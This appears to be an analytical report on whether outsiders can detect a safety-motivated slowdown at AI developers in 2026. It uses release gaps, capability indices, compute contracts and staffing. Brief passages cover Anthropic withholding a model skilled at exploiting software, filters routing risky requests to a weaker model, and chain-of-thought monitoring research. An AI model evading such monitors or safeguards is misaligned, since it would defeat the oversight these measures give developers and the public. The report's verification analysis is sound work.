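| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb 2025 |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 Mar 2025 |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 |
| GPT-5.1, 13 Nov 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | Gemini 4, by 26 Nov 2026 |
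| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | |
| | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 | |

Deciding which models to list takes some judgement. This list leaves out cheaper versions, expensive "Pro" versions and GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. It also omits Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, which Epoch scored slightly below Fable 5. The date for Gemini 4 is an upper limit, the day Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) published test results for a version of it in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

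Before August 2026, OpenAI released its flagship models 48, 113, 98, 28, 84, 49 and 77 days apart. These gaps average 71 days, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary around the average) of 30 days. Anthropic's eight gaps over the same period average 59 days, with a standard deviation of 24. The OpenAI figures exclude GPT-5.3 Codex. Including it lowers the average to 62 days but hardly changes the standard deviation.

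Google's gaps between Pro models were 54, 232 and 93 days, followed by at least 175 days without a new one in Epoch's data. Google had the longest waits, but it isn't one of the two companies whose pauses are in question.

### Why a two-week pause disappears

If a pause delays one release by the pause's full length, the delay is conventionally considered noticeable when it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the gaps between releases. Ordinary variation seldom produces a delay that long.

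| Delay in one release | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 42 days | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 3.8 |

A pause would therefore have to last about 61 days at OpenAI, or 47 at Anthropic, to stand out in a single gap between releases. A stricter test using the t distribution, which accounts for the small number of gaps, raises these figures to about 80 and 59 days. Even a pause that long could go unnoticed if it fell in a gap that would otherwise have been short.

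Something like this happened in August. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 days sooner than average, although OpenAI had halted RL on its latest models for two weeks in between. Suppose an outsider who had heard no announcements compared two possibilities, a normal gap averaging 71 days and a delayed one averaging 85, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 days. A 56-day gap would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 for a delay. An outsider who started at a 50 per cent probability of a delay would lower it to 42 per cent, moving slightly away from the truth.

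That comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI said its largest paused run was for later versions of Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, ten or eleven weeks after the first version, which is close to the usual gap.

Anthropic took 84 days to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which is 25 days, or about one standard deviation, longer than its average. The August pause may have contributed, and a dispute with the US government that took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks in June may have too.

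Would it help to watch several releases? It depends on whether the delay recurs. The average of *n* gaps has a standard error (its own typical scatter) of the standard deviation divided by √*n*. If every gap grows by the same delay, then

signal = delay ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √*n*)

and the signal strengthens as *n* grows. A single pause behaves the other way. Spread over four gaps, a 14-day delay raises the average by only 3.5 days, against a standard error of 15, and the signal drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

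Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would recur, so its effect could be judged over several gaps between releases. If it delayed each release by its full length, a single gap between Anthropic's releases might be enough to reveal it. But the wait covers only the new model's use in research, so the delay may be nearer 20 to 30 days. If the gaps varied as much as OpenAI's, a 30-day delay would reach the detection threshold after five gaps, and a 20-day delay after ten, or about two and a half years.

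Even this is optimistic, because it treats the old average as exact, when it comes from seven gaps and has a standard error of 11.5 days. Allowing for that error, the 30-day delay takes about ten gaps to detect, and the 20-day delay never becomes detectable, however long anyone watches. The delay would also leave some gaps unchanged, since companies often release several versions of a model before building a substantially better one.

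### Other reasons for a late release

A company may have a finished model that is too expensive to offer widely. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model, cost about five times as much as its predecessor and was probably about five times as large. Chips used to serve such a model to customers can't be used for research, so a company short of chips may hold the model back regardless of its safety policy.

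Competition also affects release dates. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The shared date could be a coincidence, but at least one company probably had a model ready and chose when to release it.

Governments can now interrupt a release too. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the disclosure of Mythos led the Trump administration to take on an unprecedented role as gatekeeper to the industry. A company can also give a model to selected customers months before everyone else, so anyone compiling a list of release dates has to choose which date counts.

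### The Mythos hold

Leaked drafts of a blog post made the existence of Anthropic's Mythos model public on 26 March 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave more than forty companies access under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers found them.

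By 28 May Anthropic expected to offer models of this class to all customers within weeks, once it had better safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The two share an underlying model. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker Claude model answers instead.

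Three days later the US government barred access for anyone who was not a US national, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the restriction.

The hold on general release lasted 63 days. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 during that time and a numbered successor to the preview at the end of it, though someone who saw only the company's public products might have taken the hold for a slowdown. Staff were also using Mythos in their own work. Todd reports an internal survey in which they estimated that it raised their productivity by a factor of four (a geometric mean). He doubts that figure, partly because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Even if the estimate is too high, the survey suggests that staff were using the model during the hold.

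Anthropic withheld a model that customers would have paid for, and rivals had two months to catch up. This is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to delay revenue for the sake of safeguards. But it is almost no evidence about the pace of research (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a company with a model this good at attacking software would have much the same reasons to withhold it whether its research was speeding up or slowing down.

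### How the public scores work

Release dates don't show how good each model is. A company could slow down and still keep to its schedule by releasing smaller improvements. Two public measures estimate the improvement from one model to the next.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so Epoch links old and new tests through the models that took both. Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. The underlying model is roughly

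expected score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about half. Epoch estimates all these values together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The points have no meaning beyond that scale.

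METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group first pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve

P(success) = σ(*b* × (log *h* − log *t*))

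where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of eight hours means the model has even odds on tasks that take a person eight hours. The model itself usually finishes much faster.

Both measures date progress by model release. Epoch plots each model at its release date. METR publishes a result once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. Testing takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some models. These rules are sensible for testers who depend on developers for access, but they leave the best unreleased models off the public curves.

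### What the curves show after August

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch fitted this trend to models released up to June 2026 and extended it to predict later scores. The predicted best score for 3 September, the day of Astra's release, is 165.3, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8.

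Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. So the scores of the first flagship models after the pauses were roughly in line with the earlier trend.

That is weak evidence because the index is far too coarse to show a short pause. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point. The bottom of the interval for 3 September is 3.3 points below the trend line, or 85 days of progress, so a model could be nearly three months behind the trend without looking unusual. Epoch's updates to the index also move scores by more than half a point. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161 in Epoch's trend data and 162 in Lee's comparison.

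The choice of benchmarks also matters. Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics part of the index but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A pause confined to one kind of RL task might lower one of these scores without affecting the other.

METR's curve has the same difficulty. In January, METR (2026) replaced part of its task set, and its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The change also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 per cent, although the model had not changed. At a doubling time of 131 days, a two-week delay would shorten a model's horizon by about 7 per cent.

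By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

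The update also covers work that software can't easily grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. RL has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. A long halt to RL should therefore show up first in the kinds of task where these curves have been climbing.

### Was Mythos a jump or a new trend?

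Anthropic computes its own version of the capabilities index, the AECI, from a different set of tests. Its best models improved by 13.6 points a year on the AECI up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, released two months later, scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead.

If that was the start of a faster trend, Anthropic had sped up a great deal. Its rate rises by a factor of 1.86 if the trend line bends at Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6, but in the second case the steeper line depends almost entirely on Mythos.

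Nine days after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored only one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. People who thought Mythos was a one-off argued that if it had made Anthropic's research much faster, the next model should have benefited. The other side replied that nine days was too short for that. Opus 4.7 was also a smaller model, and one commenter suggested that Anthropic might have trained it on Mythos's output, in which case it might have scored below the line without Mythos.

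That spring, Todd listed four possible explanations for the jump. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with rivals after lagging on Epoch's index. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring progress forward without making the next step any faster. Models might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, or AI might already have been speeding up the research itself. Todd thought the first two most plausible, partly because the productivity gains looked too small to explain such a large jump.

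Todd also reported that outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch's index, and guessed that Anthropic's version gave more weight to coding and long tasks. A reader pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores. Both results therefore used the same measurement but compared it with different sets of earlier models. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models and about level with the trend for the whole field, which fits the catching-up explanation rather well.

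Later releases didn't settle whether Anthropic's progress had slowed. Its score on Epoch's scale rose from 150 with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 164 with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, a rate of 18 points a year, compared with 11 over the previous nine months. But from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, across the summer of the pause, the rate was only about 7. Progress appears to speed up or slow down depending on which endpoints are chosen, and each score is uncertain by two or three points in either direction.

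In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that someone looking only at public models could fairly claim that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. METR included unreleased models when it estimated that the pace had doubled. Until November, a one-time jump was a reasonable reading of the public record, though probably wrong.

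### What a real slowdown would look like, and when

If progress across the whole field halved, from 14 points a year to 7, the best public model would fall behind Epoch's line at 7 points a year. The bottom of the prediction interval is 3.7 points below the line at the end of 2026, so the model would take about six months to fall that far behind, or about three months if progress stopped completely.

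Those months start only when the affected models begin to come out. Anthropic was training Mythos Preview in February and released the public version of its successor four months later, in June. If that gap is typical, a halving of the pace in August 2026 would become visible around June 2027. A change that began with pretraining would take longer to show. The pace more than doubled with the reasoning models of September 2024, but Epoch AI did not publish its full analysis of that acceleration until April 2026, 19 months later.

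A slowdown at one company might never appear on Epoch's main curve, which follows the best model from any developer. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI could keep setting records. An outsider would have to track the slowing company's models separately, which would mean fewer data points and more noise.

The top score can also stop rising for reasons unrelated to restraint. After Fable 5 appeared on 9 June 2026, 84 days passed before another model beat its score, the longest such gap since March 2025. During that gap, Siegler wondered in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* whether the frontier was "sort of paused", but most of the gap came before the August pauses. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, no model overtook it on Epoch's index for 352 days, even though its competitors were working as hard as they could to do so. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record.

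A slowdown in public test scores could have more ordinary causes than a safety pause. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 because RL would come to take up a large share of computing budgets, and companies could then no longer expand it so quickly. A commenter thought the slowdown had already begun in METR's 80 per cent horizons, but not in its 50 per cent horizons.

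Release holds distort the curves in another way. If a company holds every model for two months, its public curve shifts two months to the right but keeps its slope. The slope changes only when the hold gets longer or shorter:

public rate = internal rate × (1 − growth of the lag)

If the lag between finishing a model and releasing it grows by half a day each day, the public rate of progress is half the internal rate. A company could double its internal pace and look unchanged from outside if its release lag grew by three months over half a year. A company that had slowed could also look unchanged by releasing its held-back models one after another.

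Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January will be hard to identify from release dates. If the model takes nine months to train, test and release (a guess), it will reach the public around October 2027 instead of late August. That six-week delay is 1.8 standard deviations of the usual gaps between Anthropic's releases, slightly too small to stand out. By then, Anthropic's hold on the general release of new frontier models may also have moved the date, and an outsider couldn't tell how much of the delay each caused.

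## Computing power, capital spending and data centres

Anthropic's six-week delay may never show in its release dates, but it should have left many chips without their planned work. Chips cost money even when idle, the data centres that house them are visible in satellite images, and suppliers and lenders keep their own records. This evidence would be harder for an AI company to falsify than almost anything else outsiders can see, but most of it reflects decisions the company made a year or more earlier.

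### Who owns the chips and who publishes the figures

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Capital spending, which is money spent on long-lasting assets such as chips and buildings, therefore appears mainly in the cloud companies' accounts. They report it every quarter, usually within about a month of the quarter's end, but as one total for all their customers and their own products. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a developer with an eighth of the total added no chips for a year while everyone else doubled theirs, the world total would grow by 88 per cent instead of 100, and few people would guess that one developer had stopped adding chips.

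Anthropic's own accounts are more useful, but they are public only because the company was selling shares. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts its computing and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic filed the figure on 2 November, 33 days after the quarter ended, which is about as soon as such information becomes available. OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 results public, showing $34 billion of costs, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). Close to half of that went to Microsoft.

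Outsiders can also measure computing power by the electricity it needs. OpenAI has disclosed a capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2025 capacity would power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch combines such disclosures with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres, and expresses the result as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic 1.19 million. The uncertainty is large (the 90 per cent range for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million), and Epoch published the figures on 9 September 2026, more than eight months after the date they describe.

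Satellite images can help outsiders estimate the computing capacity of individual sites. Epoch AI used images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, along with another group's estimate, to work out what it cost to train GPT-4.5, and put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The training run probably ended in September 2024, but Epoch's analysis covers models released up to March 2025, so outsiders got the estimate at least six months after the run. Permits for gas turbines and backup generators can also reveal a site's planned size long before it opens. But permits and images show a site's capacity, which stays the same if half its chips go idle.

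### Contracts signed years ahead

If Anthropic put a false number in its filing, a supplier's records might contradict it. For example, when SpaceX prepared its own share sale, it disclosed that Anthropic had agreed in May to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (quoted in a blog post, Willison 2026). Anthropic would need help from several big companies, some of which compete with it, to hide a large part of its spending.

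Most of the money, though, follows from decisions Anthropic made before the pauses. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity that will start to arrive in 2027. It has also promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts to train and run its models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that some of Anthropic's other contracts cover capacity that begins only between 2028 and 2031.

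By 10 November, Anthropic had purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, an average of $17.7 billion a quarter. That average is almost 80 per cent more than the company's computing bill for the summer. Anthropic had promised to pay the money whatever it decided about pretraining.

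Anthropic owes much of this money even if it doesn't use the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counted at least $121.3 billion in such commitments to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. But Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, so a late data centre would reduce its spending even if its plans hadn't changed.

Anthropic's May contract with SpaceX is unusually flexible, since either side can end it with 90 days' notice. But if Anthropic had given notice on the first day of a six-week pause, it would have kept paying for almost seven weeks after the pause ended.

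Anthropic's short-notice purchases of computing power are a better place to look for a reaction. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned around a low forecast of its growth, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand was weak. When demand exceeds that forecast, Anthropic has to get more computing power quickly. In the third quarter, it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, about half of its computing bill. Anthropic said that this "costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

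Anthropic's August stop to some of its RL fell in that quarter. A company that suddenly needed fewer chips would presumably let its most expensive short-term rentals lapse first. Instead, Anthropic's computing bill rose by 77 per cent, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Part of the increase was price. But suppose that short-term computing cost twice as much as the long-term kind and that Anthropic had bought none of it in the second quarter, an assumption that makes the growth look as small as possible. The amount of computing would still have risen by about a third:

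(4.9 + 5.0 ÷ 2) ÷ 5.6 ≈ 1.32

Anthropic almost certainly did not cut its overall use of computing power that summer. This is only weak evidence about the RL stop, because the stop lasted several weeks of a 13-week quarter and affected an unknown share of one kind of work.

### What happens when the largest run stops

A developer's largest training run takes up less of its computing than one might expect. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving customers. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive model of that period to train. Epoch assumed that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

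63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The website AIgazine, summarising Epoch's work, gives a cost of $400 million for this run and $80 million for the final runs of OpenAI's other models. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for research, experiments and unreleased models.

The GPT-4.5 run therefore used about 6 per cent of the year's computing. Since it lasted about a third of the year, it used roughly 17 per cent of OpenAI's computing while it ran, if spending was even over the year.

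Suppose OpenAI had halted the run for six weeks. The table assumes that a dollar of computing always uses the same amount of electricity, except that idle chips draw 30 per cent of their working power and experiments draw 80 per cent as much as a final run. Both percentages are guesses, though Epoch AI notes that final runs keep the hardware busy more consistently than experiments do.

| What OpenAI does with the chips | Its electricity use | Its computing bill |
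|---|---|---|
| Leaves them idle | Down 12% | No change |
| Runs experiments | Down 3% | No change |
| Starts another training run | No change | No change |
| Serves customers | Little change | No change, though revenue may rise |
| Returns them to the cloud company | Down 17% | Down 17%, once the contract allows |

A 12 per cent drop in electricity use would have been hard to detect because OpenAI's capacity was tripling every year, or growing by about 13 per cent every six weeks. Even with the whole cluster idle, the company would have been using about as much electricity at the end of the halt as at the start.

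Leaving the cluster idle would also have been expensive. Todd put the rent of an H100 at around $2 an hour in spring 2026 and found that computing prices had risen by 30 per cent in four months, when they normally fall by about that much in a year. At $2 an hour, leaving 17 per cent of Anthropic's end-2025 chips unused for six weeks would waste about $400 million. The company could easily use them for other jobs. Forlini reports that it has spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips across its cloud suppliers.

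OpenAI's largest training run probably took an even smaller share in 2025. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. By then research and serving each took roughly half of the company's computing. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. A run as expensive as GPT-4.5's would have taken a little over 2 per cent of the 2025 budget. Because the largest run shrank while research spending nearly doubled, even an accurate record of OpenAI's largest runs would have given the wrong idea of its pace.

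These proportions may have changed since, because developers have put more computing into RL. If one run took up half of a developer's chips, leaving them idle would cut the developer's electricity use by 35 per cent. The local utility would notice, but utilities don't normally publish a single customer's load, and the developer's bill for chips would stay the same. OpenAI may have come closer to this in the summer than the example suggests, because after the break-in at Hugging Face it stopped a whole class of inference in its research clusters. That could have affected many experiments as well as the big runs, but OpenAI did not disclose how many chips fell idle or for how long.

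Anthropic's share prospectus allows a rough estimate of how much of its computing goes to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Its computing bill for the second quarter alone was $5.6 billion. Even if all $2.4 billion had fallen in that quarter, at least 57 per cent of the bill would have gone to other uses, presumably mostly research and training.

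The same article's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure in that half-year can't be right. Adding the $2.4 billion would make $12.1 billion, leaving $6.5 billion for the first quarter, but Anthropic's total operating costs in that quarter were only about $6.4 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes staff and other research expenses. Anyone looking for a pause in the research line of Anthropic's accounts will have to separate these costs first.

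The November delay is also hard to see from outside. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving its chips to post-training (reinforcement learning and the other work that follows), as it would in a normal cycle. Spending and electricity use would look much the same either way. The company has said that smaller internal projects will continue during the delay, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. An outsider would need records of what the chips were computing in order to tell a pause from a change of task.

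### Changes that would be informative

A developer that decided to grow more slowly for a year or more would eventually have more chips on order than it needed. It might cancel or postpone contracts, rent out spare capacity, tell investors to expect lower spending, or leave data centres unfinished.

A cancelled or postponed contract would be the strongest of these signs, because the developer might have to pay anyway and a rival could take its place in the queue. Between August and November, Anthropic kept adding contracts. On 26 August, five days before it disclosed its RL stop, it was negotiating to buy about $45 billion of computing over six years from Nscale, a British cloud company, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal*. The West Virginia site should open in late 2027. By October, Kahn listed Nscale among Anthropic's suppliers. Deals signed with SpaceX between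 May and October gave Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. An arrangement followed on 26 October in which a new company, funded by banks and Blackstone, will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027.

Anthropic's reported commitments also rose. Its commitment to Google grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week to 2 November. Its overall commitments grew by another $5.5 billion by 10 November, according to the same filing in which Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Press accounts of the filings mention no cancellations or postponements.

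There is less evidence about OpenAI. In September, after OpenAI's pauses, Epoch AI was still reporting the company's commitment to triple its spending on computing in 2026, with no sign of a cut. But OpenAI could have postponed an order worth a few billion dollars in August without the public hearing about it.

Renting out chips is an ambiguous sign of a slowdown, because the developer may still be training new models or may simply have more chips than it can put to good use. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, now rents computing power to its competitors Anthropic and Google. In the passage that Willison quotes, SpaceX described training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting out some of the capacity there. Renting out chips would be much better evidence of a slowdown if the developer had recently been short of them, as Anthropic was in the summer. But Anthropic was still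 renting computing power from others in the autumn.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Its first results as a listed company will probably appear in February or March 2027 and will cover the quarter to the end of December. The pretraining delay runs into January, so any effect on spending will be spread over two quarters. A forecast of lower research spending for the rest of 2027 would be far more informative.

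Satellite images can show that work on a data centre building site has stopped, but sites often stall because electrical transformers are late. The images are much less useful for finding idle chips in a finished building.

### Money, chips, electricity or caution

If a developer's computing power grew more slowly than planned, an outsider would still have to rule out several ordinary causes.

Anthropic seems unlikely to be short of money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's building plans, much of it arranged in early 2026 before the company's revenue jumped, and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing at the leading developers. Lenders do want some protection,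 and Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults. If money became tight, lenders would probably ask for more such guarantees before Anthropic gave up any chips.

A developer short of chips would be paying high prices for whatever it could get, much as Anthropic did in the third quarter. If electricity were the problem, the delays would start with the suppliers, who would have chips but not enough power to run them. Weak sales are another possible cause. Nolan notes that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent in the third quarter, after about 144 per cent in the second. A company whose customers were buying less than it expected would need fewer chips for purely commercial reasons.

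A developer that slowed down out of caution would turn down chips even though it had the money, electricity and customers for them. That would be hard to explain any other way, and neither company has shown this pattern in public. A developer could also hold back its research and use all its new chips to serve customers. Its total spending would then keep rising, and outsiders would need to know how it was split between research and serving customers to notice the slowdown.

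### Should only a cut in computing growth count?

On a strict view, a developer has slowed only when its computing power grows more slowly for a sustained period, perhaps a year, and a pause of a few weeks is just a change of schedule. This view has considerable merit, because OpenAI could have halted its largest run in 2024 and still had more than 80 per cent of its computing power available for other work. A company can announce a pause while giving up almost nothing, but its suppliers would notice if it gave up a year's growth in chips.

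In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, more efficient training methods supply only a factor of 3 out of a total of 9. If computing power stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the company would need two years to reach the same factor of 9. The slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. A single six-week delay, by comparison, would set it back by at most about an eighth of a year's progress.

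The strict view has serious problems as a definition, though. It would exclude a developer that stopped all training tomorrow and used every chip to serve customers, as well as one that decided in August 2026 to stop growing but had to take delivery of chips it had already ordered. And if AI systems helped researchers so much that efficiency grew by a factor of 9 a year instead of 3, a company with no new chips would meet the definition while progressing as fast as before.

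A year of flat computing power at a company with plenty of money and customers would be about the most convincing evidence of a slowdown that outsiders could get, though a real slowdown might take a year or two to produce it. Knowing how much computing power goes to research and training alone would be even more useful. Anthropic already separates research costs from the cost of serving customers in its accounts, so it could publish that figure every quarter to let outsiders check.

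## Hiring, staff statements and research publications

A developer may be tied to its chip contracts for years, but it can move its researchers to other work within days. If it really stops some of its training, the people who ran that training need other work, and some of them may talk about it.

### Where the staff went

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) says that the company redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but not how many people moved, from which teams or for how long. Even if every researcher had moved for the two weeks of the RL pause, OpenAI would have lost only about 4 per cent of a year's research labour.

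Anthropic said it moved about 150 product engineers in the spring, but gave no number for the researchers it rotated out of pretraining and RL, whose absence would have affected its models more. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count made on 28 July by Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, who found 5,567 people on LinkedIn who worked at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. By that count, the 150 engineers were under 3 per cent of Anthropic's staff. The totals include salespeople and recruiters, and a company could move half its pretraining researchers to safety work without changing its total.

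Job advertisements are more specific but take little effort to post. OpenAI has advertised for researchers to study how well monitors can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Another of the company's alignment postings, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, was already online in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so an outsider who saw such an advertisement in August could not safely have concluded that it resulted from the pause. An open position also doesn't show that the company has hired anyone.

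Reorganisations get more press attention, and OpenAI had several in 2026. Early in the year it broke up its mission alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the company merged safety and research under a single vice president, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left.

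In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) dates this to the end of July, about a week before the company decided that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI denied the report and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget added a correction to its own story, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), saying that only the team's head had changed. The former head, Dylan Scandinaro, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

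Outsiders could read this as OpenAI weakening the group most likely to call for a pause, putting risk assessment closer to the engineers who build the models, or preparing for a share sale. OpenAI had already been shifting people for commercial reasons. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) described researchers leaving in the winter as the company concentrated on its main product. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this and said long-term research still took up most of OpenAI's computing and investment.

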